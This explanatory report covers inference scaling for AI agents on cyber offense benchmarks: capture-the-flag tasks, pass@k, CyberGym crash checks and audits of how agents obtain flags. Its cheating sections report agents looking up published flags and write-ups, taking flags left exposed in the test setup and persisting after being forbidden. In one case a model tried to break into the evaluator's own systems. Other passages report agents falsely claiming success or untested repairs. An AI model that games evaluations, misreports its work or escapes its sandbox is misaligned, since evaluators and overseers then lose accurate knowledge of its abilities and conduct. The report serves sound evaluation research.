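# Inference scaling on cyber offense tasks with automatic success checks

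## Checkable tasks, repeated attempts and inference compute

Inference compute is the computation an AI model uses to work on a task after training. Researchers usually measure it in dollars or tokens, the words and word fragments a language model reads and writes. Inference scaling is the change in success as inference compute grows. Many papers use the terms "test-time compute" and "test-time scaling" instead.

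In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained neural networks to play the game Hex, then varied the size of the tree of possible continuations that a trained network could search before each move, from 1 to 512 nodes. Larger trees made the same network play much better, up to a plateau, and could replace some of its training compute. Language models also do better at mathematics when they work longer. According to *More compute, more capability*, a summary of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gains appear strongest where a model can check its work and recover from mistakes, such as in code, cyber and mathematics.

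Cyber offense means finding and using weaknesses in computer systems. As in games and mathematics, a program can often check whether an attempt worked, so extra inference compute may help as much as it does in those fields. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Boyi Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect large gains. Intruders usually know when an attack has worked, because it gives them access or data they didn't have before, and the money at stake can justify spending a lot on compute. How large the gains are depends a good deal on the quality of the check.

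### The parts of a checkable cyber task

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do what it should not. Many of the definitions of *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, are broader and also cover weak procedures and controls. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain a forbidden effect, such as reading another user's files. A researcher may know of a vulnerability without having an exploit for it. For example, they may know that a program mishandles some input but have no way to use the mistake to take control of the machine.

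A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, turns this work into a puzzle. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a weakness. The solver typically gets a description and some starter files, and solves the task by recovering the flag and submitting it. Evaluators have taken many of these puzzles from human competitions. The tasks Wei and colleagues used included 90 from a contest for high-school students and the 40 in Cybench, a benchmark that draws on four competitions.

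The solver in these tests is an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. In a CTF, the model repeatedly issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. An attempt (also called a "trajectory" or "rollout") is one run of the agent from a fresh start, and the token budget is the maximum number of tokens the agent may use in an attempt.

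A checker, often called a verifier or an oracle, is the program or rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded. It has to be independent of the agent, because a language model may report a success that never happened. In *AgentXploit* (2026), a system for testing the security of AI agents, an exploit counts only when an external checker, not the attacking agent, confirms its effect. The company XBOW also used independent checks in its bug-hunting tool, which reached the top of the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, attributes the result to fixed, non-AI checks of the tool's findings.

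### Four properties of a good check

Hex has a nearly ideal success check. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to join their own two sides with an unbroken chain wins. The check is exact, since whether a chain exists is not a matter of judgment. It takes so little compute that Jones could run about a thousand evaluation matches a second on one graphics processor. The player can see the result, and a player who loses can clear the board and start again with nothing carried over.

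The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives a related list of properties that make it easy to train AI on a task. "Objective truth" and "low noise" on that list mean that the check is exact, while fast checking and checking many solutions at once mean that it takes few resources. The list omits visible results and restarts, presumably because whoever trains a model controls both, whereas an agent working on a target may control neither. For a fair comparison between scaling methods, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) requires task domains that differ in these two properties, namely the feedback they provide and whether an agent can undo its actions. Wei also lists a continuous reward, a score that ranks one failure above another. The win rule in Hex offers no such score, and neither does the usual CTF, where an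 almost correct flag earns nothing.

The benefit of telling an agent whether its answer is correct varies by task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran the same models under two conditions. In one, the agent was told only that each submission had been received. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct and could continue if it was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many disciplines, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath, which has expert-level mathematics problems, feedback made no significant difference, though the sample had only twelve problems. All the cyber tasks in the study ran with feedback, so there is no such comparison for them.

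Each kind of cyber check falls short of the check in Hex in a different way. A flag check is exact and takes almost no compute, since a program only compares two strings, but a matching string does not show how the agent got it. A crash check also takes little compute to repeat, and a sanitizer (a tool built into a test version of a program that stops it and reports any misuse of memory) makes the crash easy to detect. However, a program can crash for reasons other than the vulnerability being tested. A check for a working exploit comes closest to what an attacker wants, but it is harder to write because a program may offer several equivalent routes or suffer damage that the checker does not observe. *AgentXploit* acknowledges this limit.

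An agent can start over on some targets but not others. Wei and colleagues contrast a program file on the attacker's own machine, which an agent can analyse repeatedly from the same starting point, with a login page that locks accounts after several failures. They call the login page "stateful". McFadyen and colleagues use "stateful" for tasks in which the agent's changes persist from one step to the next within an attempt, including CTFs that an agent can start afresh. Because these meanings differ, "resettable" is a safer word for the property that repeated attempts need.

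For these reasons, "near-verifiable" describes cyber offense better than "verifiable". Wei and colleagues make the stronger claim that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), an earlier paper that shares an author with theirs, sets a stricter standard. It distinguishes checkers that never pass a wrong answer, such as formal proof checkers, from imperfect ones, such as unit tests, which pass some faulty programs. A flag comparison is as exact as a proof checker in checking the string, but it is closer to a unit test as a check of the skill that the string is supposed to demonstrate.

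### Serial and parallel scaling

An evaluator can use extra inference compute for one longer attempt (serial scaling) or for several separate attempts (parallel scaling). In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), more expensive runs on Cybench typically explored for longer, ran more commands and had more chances to recover from mistakes. On a defensive benchmark in the same study, more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher, so the Cybench pattern does not extend to all security work.

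Wei and colleagues observed that an agent sometimes gets stuck on one approach and keeps issuing the same command. Raising the step limit does little to help in such cases, but a new attempt may start with a better idea.

When total compute is fixed, longer attempts mean fewer attempts. Ten million tokens can be used for one attempt of ten million or ten attempts of one million, and McFadyen and colleagues compare splits of this sort. The ten short attempts help little if each ends before the agent has made any progress.

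Parallel scaling also requires a way to pick out a correct output from many, most of which may be wrong. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports results on MATH, a set of competition math problems. With enough tries, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 98% of the problems, but a majority vote among its answers stayed near 43%. A right answer that appears once in fifty tries will usually lose the vote to a more common wrong answer, but a checker can still identify it.

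Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured the same gap in programming. A version of their model Codex solved 37.7% of 164 small programming problems with one try each. With 100 tries per problem, it solved 44.5% when they kept the solution to which the model gave the highest average probability, and 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose. A checker turns many poor attempts into one known success because it discards the failures, which then use up only compute, and because it lets the agent or its operator stop at the first attempt that passes.

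This works only as far as one can trust a pass. Suppose that each attempt at a task is right with probability p, and that the checker passes every right answer along with a fraction f of the wrong ones. The first answer to pass is then right with probability

p / (p + f(1 − p))

and Iyengar proves, for a more general case, that success cannot rise above this ceiling however many attempts the budget allows. With p at 5% and f at 1%, the ceiling is 84%. On a harder task, with p at 0.5%, the same checker gives a ceiling of 33%. Small budgets hardly reveal the problem, since there are few wrong answers for the checker to let through; it appears as the attempts pile up. Stroebl and colleagues found the practical counterpart in programming. Weaker models produced false passes at higher rates, and in many cases no number of retries could have brought a weak model up to the accuracy of a strong model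 answering once.

### pass@k and the single attempt

The usual measure of parallel scaling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen and colleagues supplied the standard estimator. Run n attempts, where n is at least k, count the successes c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. For a whole benchmark, one averages the result over the tasks.

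Wei and colleagues ran 12 attempts by default. If 2 of them succeed, pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, is 2/12, or 16.7%. There are C(12, 3) = 220 ways to pick three attempts, and C(10, 3) = 120 of these include only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 120/220, or 45.5%. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 2/12)³, gives 42.1%, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the pass@k estimator requires that the attempts be independent draws and that their number, n, be reasonably large relative to k. If 12 attempts produce 1 success, the formula gives a pass@10 of 83%, but that estimate depends entirely on one run.

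A benchmark's average score is not enough to calculate pass@k. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, and if every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. Iyengar's measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Retries help most on tasks that an agent solves occasionally, and the average doesn't show how many of those there are.

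The single-attempt success rate is the right measure for someone who must act on the agent's only answer, while pass@k suits someone who needs just one success and can recognise it. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the AI security company Irregular describes some challenges on which models found the flag in 30% to 60% of runs. Irregular counts these as solved because four or five runs, at about $2 each, would probably reveal the flag. An evaluator who reported only the single-attempt rate would have called the models unreliable on the same challenges.

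Best-of-k scores with extended reasoning are not directly comparable to single-attempt scores at a fixed budget. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, makes this point about published Cybench results, where the two kinds of score differ by exactly the effect of the extra inference compute. Its own protocol allows one attempt of at most five steps. The total compute behind a pass@k score is also easy to overlook. Ten attempts with a budget of a million tokens each can use ten million tokens, so the fair comparison is with one attempt that has a budget of ten million.

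Finally, pass@k assumes that the agent makes all k attempts under the same conditions. Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for targets that an attacker cannot reset. If a login page locks the account after a few failures, the eighth attempt does not have the same chance of success as the first, so the single-attempt rate is more informative.

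## What a captured flag proves

How much a captured flag shows about an agent's skill depends on how the evaluator set up the task and how the agent obtained the flag.

### From task files to a score

Three public benchmarks illustrate the usual design. *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang et al., 2023) describes InterCode-CTF, which has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a contest and practice site that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska et al., 2024) has 200 university-level challenges from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, New York University's annual competition. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) has 40 professional-level tasks from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It measures difficulty by the time the first human team needed to solve each task, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

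Each InterCode-CTF task consists of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag, according to *InterCode* (2023). The evaluator copies the files into a container, an isolated environment, because an agent might try commands that could permanently damage a real machine. If the task is to attack a server, Cybench runs the server in a separate container that the agent can reach only over the network. The agent may also get a copy of the server's code. In the example Zhang and colleagues describe, this copy contains a dummy flag, and only the running server has the real one.

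The agent then runs one command per round until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds. Shao and colleagues set a limit of 48 hours, as in the original competitions.

The rules for submitting and scoring flags vary, even between versions of one benchmark. In the original Cybench tests, the first answer ended the run. The checker also gave credit if the real flag appeared in the output of a command, even if the agent never submitted it. *NYU CTF Bench* gives the model a tool to check during the attempt whether a candidate flag is correct. Shao and colleagues ran each challenge five times and counted it as solved if any run succeeded. The version of Cybench in *Beyond Success Rate* has 39 tasks and allows three submissions. It ignores capitalisation and averages three runs instead of taking the best. Two Cybench scores are comparable only if the evaluators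 used the same rules.

An agent can also miss a flag for reasons unrelated to skill. Yang et al. verified their 100 tasks by hand, but *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) excluded some of them as unsolvable. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found 26 challenges in NYU CTF Bench that needed repair, for reasons such as missing files. To ensure that every Cybench task could be solved, Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each one. Some models also refuse tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 runs.

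### Why guessing fails, and what it leaves open

There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty lower-case letters, so an agent guessing at random has almost no chance of hitting a flag of that length. Real flags are less random, because they usually have a known prefix and the secret part is often a readable phrase with digits in place of some letters.

Guessing a flag hardly ever works. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, searched the logs of its past evaluations. It found that every model it examined had tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, for instance by combining words from the task description. None of these guesses was right. A correct flag is therefore very strong evidence that the agent obtained the string from somewhere rather than guessing it.

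A captured flag shows that the agent submitted the correct string, but it is much weaker evidence of where the string came from. The agent may have exploited the vulnerability as intended, or it may have found the flag exposed in its environment. CAISI once discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file. Many competitors publish their solutions after a contest, so an agent with internet access may find a write-up that includes the flag. A model may also have memorized the solution from its training data.

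A shortcut is a way of passing the check without showing the skill the check is meant to test. Many evaluators call this cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) uses the word without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, and the audits below use it in much the same way.

Whether a web search counts as a shortcut depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Real attackers can search the web, and human competitors routinely look up techniques and documentation. However, someone attacking a new target will not find a page that gives the answer. CAISI treats a search as a shortcut if it turns up information that would not be available in the real setting the task imitates.

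### Tracing flags to their source

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) built CTF-ABACUS, a system for working out from an agent's log how the agent got the flag. They tested it on 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including InterCode-CTF and Cybench. Each attempt had a $3 cost limit, and the agents recovered 1,056 flags.

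For each attempt, CTF-ABACUS puts the agent's commands and their outputs in order and labels each by its stage in an attack, from gathering information to exploiting the target. It then looks for the first appearance of the flag, which a program can locate exactly, and the first command that exploited the target. Identifying that command takes judgment, so two language models from different companies assess it separately. CTF-ABACUS treats a flag as backed by an exploit only if the target revealed it after such a command. If the flag first appears in the model's own reasoning, human reviewers decide where it came from.

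To test these verdicts, security researchers judged a sample of 92 cases without seeing what CTF-ABACUS had decided. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the solves it had judged genuine and 86.7% of the cases in which it had found no demonstrated exploit. The method is fairly reliable, but its percentages are approximate.

An observed exploit backed 72.9% of the recovered flags, with benchmarks ranging from 62% on Cybench to 87%. The model worked out another 10.9% of the flags in its reasoning, without any command displaying them. Human reviewers accepted these as real derivations, which for a puzzle are arguably as good as an exploit. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. This share was 8.6% on CTFTiny, a lightweight benchmark, and 31.0% on Cybench.

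The agent came across 151 of the unsupported flags because they were exposed, and it recalled or looked up only 17 from published solutions. The exposure may be more the fault of whoever set up the task than of the agent. Milner and colleagues also acknowledge that even a human reviewer cannot always tell an exploit from a shortcut on trivial challenges.

Removing faulty challenges would solve only part of the problem. The agents recovered at least one flag on 196 challenges. On 46.4% of these, every recovery used an exploit, and on 13.3% none did. On the other 40.3%, some models exploited the target and others got the flag another way. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models.

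Simple filters do not help much either. Milner and colleagues tried to identify unsupported flags from keywords in the command that first displayed the flag. The filter selected 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of those backed by an exploit. The same command can be legitimate analysis on one task and reveal a carelessly exposed flag on another, so an auditor has to look at what came before it.

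### Why estimates of cheating differ so much

Published estimates of cheating on Cybench differ more than a hundredfold. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported that agents succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of the centre's Cybench logs, a figure they present as a lower bound. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs.

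Kouremetis and colleagues at Dreadnode, an AI security company, ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, once under each of three sets of instructions. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating, while the other two forbade it, one more sternly than the other. A language model and a pattern-matching program examined every log, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements. At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated, and 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% when the researchers counted those 78 passes as failures.

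The two percentages have different denominators. Hamin and Edelman divided by all logs, including failures, while Kouremetis and colleagues divided only by passes. The 78 passes with cheating are 15% of the 506 baseline runs, still about fifty times CAISI's figure.

The definitions of cheating differ as well. CAISI counted only runs that succeeded because the agent had found a solution online, and a person confirmed each one. It found four such runs, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's older model o3. Kouremetis and colleagues counted every pass with any sign of cheating in the log, even if the agent searched for a solution, found nothing and then solved the task by itself.

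Dreadnode's agents also had tools made for searching the web and retrieving pages, which made solutions easier to find. CAISI's agents could reach the internet only through general programming tools. Of the 167 baseline runs with cheating, 161 involved the web. Dreadnode's models were also newer, and in CAISI's logs only the more recent and capable agents had solved a task this way. CAISI also used all 40 tasks, some of them easy enough that an agent may have had little reason to look for help.

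Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations may have found less cheating because their default instructions already discouraged it. That does not explain CAISI's low figure, since *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI's Cybench instructions had no rule against looking up flags or walkthroughs. Neither audit varied tasks, tools, models and definitions separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap.

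The 26.1% figure probably understates what the models could do honestly, because an agent that looks up a solution may be able to solve the task without it. At baseline, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two of them without signs of cheating. Under the milder rule against cheating, it passed eleven, nine of them cleanly. Across all models, the average rate of clean passes rose to 36.0% under the milder rule and 34.4% under the stricter one. These rates are a better guide to honest performance than the baseline figure. Results for single models are less certain. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance.

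Instructions did not end the cheating. Under the stern rule, eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating. Web searches for solutions became much rarer, but attempts to find the flag in the test system itself rose from 15 to 20.

AISI found similar behaviour in its own cyber evaluations, where every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues saw a clear relationship between capability and cheating, so there is little reason to expect cheating to decline on its own as models improve. When asked, the models said their cheating was wrong less than half the time, so asking them is not a reliable check. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result.

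Such reviews can catch serious problems with the task. In one case, AISI accidentally set up a task that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

### Published solutions and live challenges

Most of the cases Dreadnode found involved web searches, whereas Milner and colleagues found mostly exposed flags. This may be because Milner and colleagues used D-CIPHER, an agent that has no dedicated web search tool by default.

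Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a search tool and had the agent begin each task with a web search. Its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63 of them, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, such as a software package for the benchmark that contained all the flags. In the other 8, it used a published write-up. Some of the improvement may still be legitimate, because a search can also turn up general techniques.

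Looking up a solution during a test is different from having seen it in training. CAISI notes that an agent can look up solutions even to tasks that appeared after its model's release, which cannot be in the training data. Cutting off internet access prevents look-ups, but the model can still use any solutions it saw in training.

To avoid both problems, Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live competitions with new challenges. The agents shared a single team account. A program sent the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge, so that the agents would not distort the human rankings. The researchers tested three models, each with two kinds of agent software, and allowed three attempts per challenge. On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of the NYU CTF Bench challenges.

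Memorised solutions could explain this gap. The benchmark's newest challenges date from 2023, and all three models had training data from after that year. But the live challenges may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that the website CTFtime assigns to competitions. The weights were broadly similar, but they rate whole events, not single challenges, and the researchers call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

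Earlier tests by Shao and colleagues showed a sign of memorisation. Anthropic's Claude 3 scored 1,500 points on challenges from the 2022 CSAW final, more than the human median of 1,321, but no points on challenges from the 2023 final. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 challenges appeared after the model's training data ended.

Lee and colleagues also told agents to rely on reasoning rather than remembered information about the task. Across two models, the success rate on NYU CTF Bench fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They attribute the drop largely to contamination. But agents may have read the instruction more broadly and set aside ordinary security knowledge, which would also lower the score.

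Milner and colleagues found that only nine of the 1,056 flags were recalled, so models seem to rarely reproduce a flag from memory. But a model that remembers how to solve a challenge and then carries out the attack would count as a genuine solver in their audit, even if it would have failed on an unfamiliar problem.

A drawback of live competitions for research on inference scaling is that they are short, and Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. An evaluator who wants hundreds of attempts per task will usually have to reuse old challenges and restrict the agent's internet access. CAISI now lets agents in its cyber evaluations install software packages and visit approved websites, but blocks the rest of the internet. It did not block all access because agents also used the internet for legitimate purposes, such as reading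 documentation.

### Effects on rankings and training

In Dreadnode's baseline runs, some models took shortcuts more often than others, which can distort the models' ranking as well as inflate their scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but GPT-5.5 had 15 clean passes and Claude Opus 4.8 had 8. Under the milder rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 had 20 clean passes and GPT-5.5 had 17, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The large baseline gap therefore seems to reflect how readily the models looked for existing solutions more than how well they could solve the tasks.

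Milner and colleagues ranked their six models twice, first by all recovered flags and then by only the flags backed by an observed exploit. The stricter standard lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order. On individual benchmarks it ranged from −0.06 to 0.88. With only six models, a few swaps between models with similar scores can change these correlations considerably. Lee and colleagues found the same order on NYU CTF Bench and in the live competitions, but they compared only three models.

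The size of the correction depended more on the benchmark than on the model. It averaged 11.4% on CTFTiny and 29.8% on InterCode-CTF. An evaluator therefore cannot measure the effect of shortcuts on one benchmark and subtract the same percentage from scores on another. The number of attempts also matters, because each one is another chance to come across a shortcut.

Shortcuts can also enter training data. Shao and colleagues suggested that models could learn from CTFs by attempting challenges repeatedly, with a correct flag as the signal of success. CTF-Dojo, a 2025 collection of 658 challenges, was used in a similar way. According to Milner and colleagues, its developers trained agents on 486 runs that had ended in the correct flag, which raised success rates by up to 11.6 percentage points. Nobody examined how the agents in those runs had reached the flag, so the training data could have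 included runs that used shortcuts.

It is not clear how many did. A model trained on such runs might learn to look for exposed flags as well as to exploit vulnerabilities, and either could raise its benchmark score. There is some evidence that training can encourage this behaviour. Kouremetis and colleagues cite research by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, made models more sensitive to what a grader rewards than to what the user or developer intends.

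## Confirming a vulnerability by reproducing a crash

Ordinary software has no planted flag, so evaluators need other evidence that an agent has found a flaw. A crash can provide that evidence for memory errors. The agent supplies an input, the evaluator runs the program on it, and a sanitizer reports any misuse of memory.

### What a sanitizer detects

C and C++ programs manage memory directly, and neither language stops them from reading past the end of a block of memory or using a block they have already released. These errors often have no visible effect, because the program reads or overwrites whatever is in that memory and continues. Developers can expose them by building a test version of the program with a sanitizer, which common compilers include as an option. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) explains that the compiler adds checks at potentially unsafe points in the code. If a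 check fails during a run, the program stops and prints an error report.

AddressSanitizer detects reads and writes outside permitted memory, MemorySanitizer detects the use of memory the program never initialized, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects operations whose result the language leaves undefined. A sanitizer's report usually gives the type of error and lists the function calls that led to it.

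A sanitizer report is stronger evidence than a model's statement that some code is unsafe. The model may have overlooked a check elsewhere in the program that prevents the problem, whereas the report shows that the error happens on a particular input. Other people can confirm this by running the same input. Agents' own accounts are less reliable. Wang and colleagues saw agents declare success too early or wrongly, and Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, saw agents claim to have repaired a flaw without testing the repair. However, a sanitizer checks only the code that a given input reaches, so a run without an error report does not show that a program is safe.

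Sanitizers also helped produce the tasks that evaluators now use to test agents. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for failures. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects, and by May 2025 it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities. For each one, it keeps an input that causes the crash and monitors whether the developers have fixed the flaw. ARVO, a research collection, packages many of these cases in containers so that others can reproduce them, but it does not define tasks or scores for agents.

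### CyberGym's before-and-after check

CyberGym turns this material into a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. ARVO supplied 1,368 of them, and Wang and colleagues collected 139 more recent ones from OSS-Fuzz. For each vulnerability, they searched the project's history for the change that stopped OSS-Fuzz's input from causing a crash. That gave them a vulnerable version of the program and a repaired one. A language model then rewrote the developers' note on the change as a short description of the flaw.

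In the standard setting, the agent receives the description and the vulnerable source code. The median description has 24 words, and the median project has 387,491 lines of code. The agent writes an input, often called a proof of concept, runs it on the vulnerable program, reads the output and revises the input if necessary. According to a survey that Wang and colleagues cite, human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

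The checker runs the agent's input on both the vulnerable and repaired versions. The input passes if it causes a sanitizer crash only in the vulnerable version.

Without the second condition, any crash would earn credit. Large programs often contain several flaws, and an agent may trigger one unrelated to the description. If the repair did not fix that flaw, the input will crash the repaired version too, and the checker will reject it. In the original tests, 759 inputs crashed the repaired version. Some of these led Wang and colleagues to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete repairs.

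The check takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but the agent can only test whether its input crashes the vulnerable version. It has no access to the repaired version, so it cannot be sure that a crash will count.

CyberGym has four difficulty levels, which differ in what the agent receives:

- Level 0 provides only the vulnerable code.
- Level 1, the standard setting, adds the description.
- Level 2 adds the list of function calls from the original crash.
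- Level 3 adds the repair itself and the repaired code.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at Level 0 and about 9% at Level 1, and did considerably better with the extra information at the two higher levels.

### Scores from 2025 to 2026

CyberGym was hard for 2025 models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on the full benchmark, at 17.9%. Most successes came on tasks with simple inputs. The success rate was only around 10% when the original crashing input was longer than 100 bytes, which was the case in about two thirds of the tasks.

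In these early tests, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of a 300-task sample with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, while three other models gained only modestly from extra reasoning. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 with four agent programs, each at an average cost of about $2 per task. The four had similar scores, but at least one of them succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks, nearly double the best individual result. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to complementary abilities, though some of it may come from having four attempts.

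Scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst. In June, Sina's *OpenAI“抓虫AI”登顶测试榜 能发现漏洞更能一键打补丁* (2026) reported 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In November, Ding and Wu (2026) published a complete run of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. The model scored 85.3%. According to depthfirst, several companies claim more than 90%. It considers Level 1 saturated and warns that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill.

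A CyberGym score also depends on the software around the model. Tencent (2026) reported 84.0% for its own system, which runs on the older GLM-5.1. Zhipu AI had reported 68.7% for the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tencent calls its result pass@1, but one of its attempts can include several cooperating agents, many candidate inputs and an internal review. Tencent attributes the 15.3-point difference to its system's design but does not say how many tokens either system used, so extra inference compute may explain part of the difference.

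As with CTFs, agents can look up answers because the vulnerabilities are public. Tencent told its agents not to search for them but did not block internet access, and had to discard and repeat 127 runs in which agents searched anyway. Ding and Wu turned off the agent's web tools.

Memorisation is harder to exclude for recent models. Wang and colleagues compared four models' success on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference. But CyberGym's newest vulnerability dates from April 2025, so the comparison cannot be made for models with later training data. The evaluation company Vals AI makes the same comparison using vulnerabilities collected after CyberGym's.

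### Any crashing input or only the final one

An agent may try many inputs during one attempt. An evaluator can credit the attempt if any of them passes the check, or only if the input the agent declares final passes. Suppose an agent's second input passes, but the agent keeps working and declares a third input final, which crashes both versions. The attempt succeeds only under the first rule.

When any passing input earns credit, one attempt resembles a pass@k test, because the agent doesn't have to know which of its crashes is the right one. If only the final input counts, the agent must decide for itself whether a crash matches the description, much like a researcher reporting a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

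Ding and Wu followed CyberGym's leaderboard guidance, which requires scoring by the final input. Their agent could test any number of inputs on the vulnerable version, but only the one it saved as its answer counted. This rule makes auditing easier because there is at most one input per task to examine.

The rule would have little effect if the agent could test its inputs on the repaired version before choosing one. Tencent's first run scored 85.1%, but part of it used feedback from the repaired version, which CyberGym does not allow. Tencent replaced the feedback with an internal reviewer that compared each crash with the description, and the score fell to 84.0%. This small drop is not a reliable measure of how much the feedback helped, because only part of the first run used it and two runs can differ by chance.

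### The 2026 audit of CyberGym

An input that passes the check shows that the two versions behave differently, but not why. Ding and Wu therefore examined separately whether each task's materials were consistent with each other and whether the inputs that passed had triggered the intended flaw. They defined the intended flaw, or reference target, as the flaw that caused the crash supplied with the task.

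For the first part, they compared that crash with the description, the patch and the two versions of the code in all 1,507 tasks. A language model assessed every task twice. The two assessments agreed on 1,400 tasks, and human experts settled the other 107.

Ding and Wu found inconsistencies in 338 tasks, or 22.4%. The most common problem, in 205 tasks, was that the repaired version still contained a flaw that matched the description. In 178 of these, the repair was incomplete, for example because the developers had fixed one copy of the faulty code and missed another. In the other 27, the description was so broad that it also covered a separate flaw. In such tasks, an agent can follow the description correctly and still fail because its input also crashes the repaired version.

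In another 110 tasks, the description and the repair both concerned a different flaw from the one that caused the reference crash. An agent that follows the description may then reproduce the wrong flaw, and whether it passes depends on whether the repaired version also fixes that flaw. The remaining 23 tasks had a misleading description or an unrelated repair, but not both.

For the second part, Ding and Wu studied the final inputs from their GLM-5.3 run. They counted a passing input as hitting the target if its error type and last three relevant function calls matched those of the reference crash. They used a language model to look for the underlying cause of nearly all the other crashes.

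Of the 1,286 inputs that passed the check, 89 had triggered a different flaw, by this procedure, and 10 had crashed the program without a valid sanitizer report. Counting all 99 as failures lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%. The effect varies widely with the condition of the task:

| Finding about the task | Tasks | Usual pass rate | Pass rate if the input must hit the target |
|---|---|---|---|
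| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Flaw matching the description remains after repair | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
| Description and repair concern another flaw | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Misleading description | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Unrelated repair | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

Correcting the task materials would not remove all the wrong passes. Even where Ding and Wu found no inconsistency, 39 of the 1,052 passing inputs had triggered a flaw other than the intended one. In a task based on HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display, the agent's input triggered a flaw in a different part of the font-reading code. It passed because the repaired version also included an unrelated fix for that flaw.

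The check also fails some inputs that should pass. Of the 149 final inputs that crashed both versions, 20 appear to have hit the intended flaw. Adding them to the confirmed passes would give a score of 80.1%.

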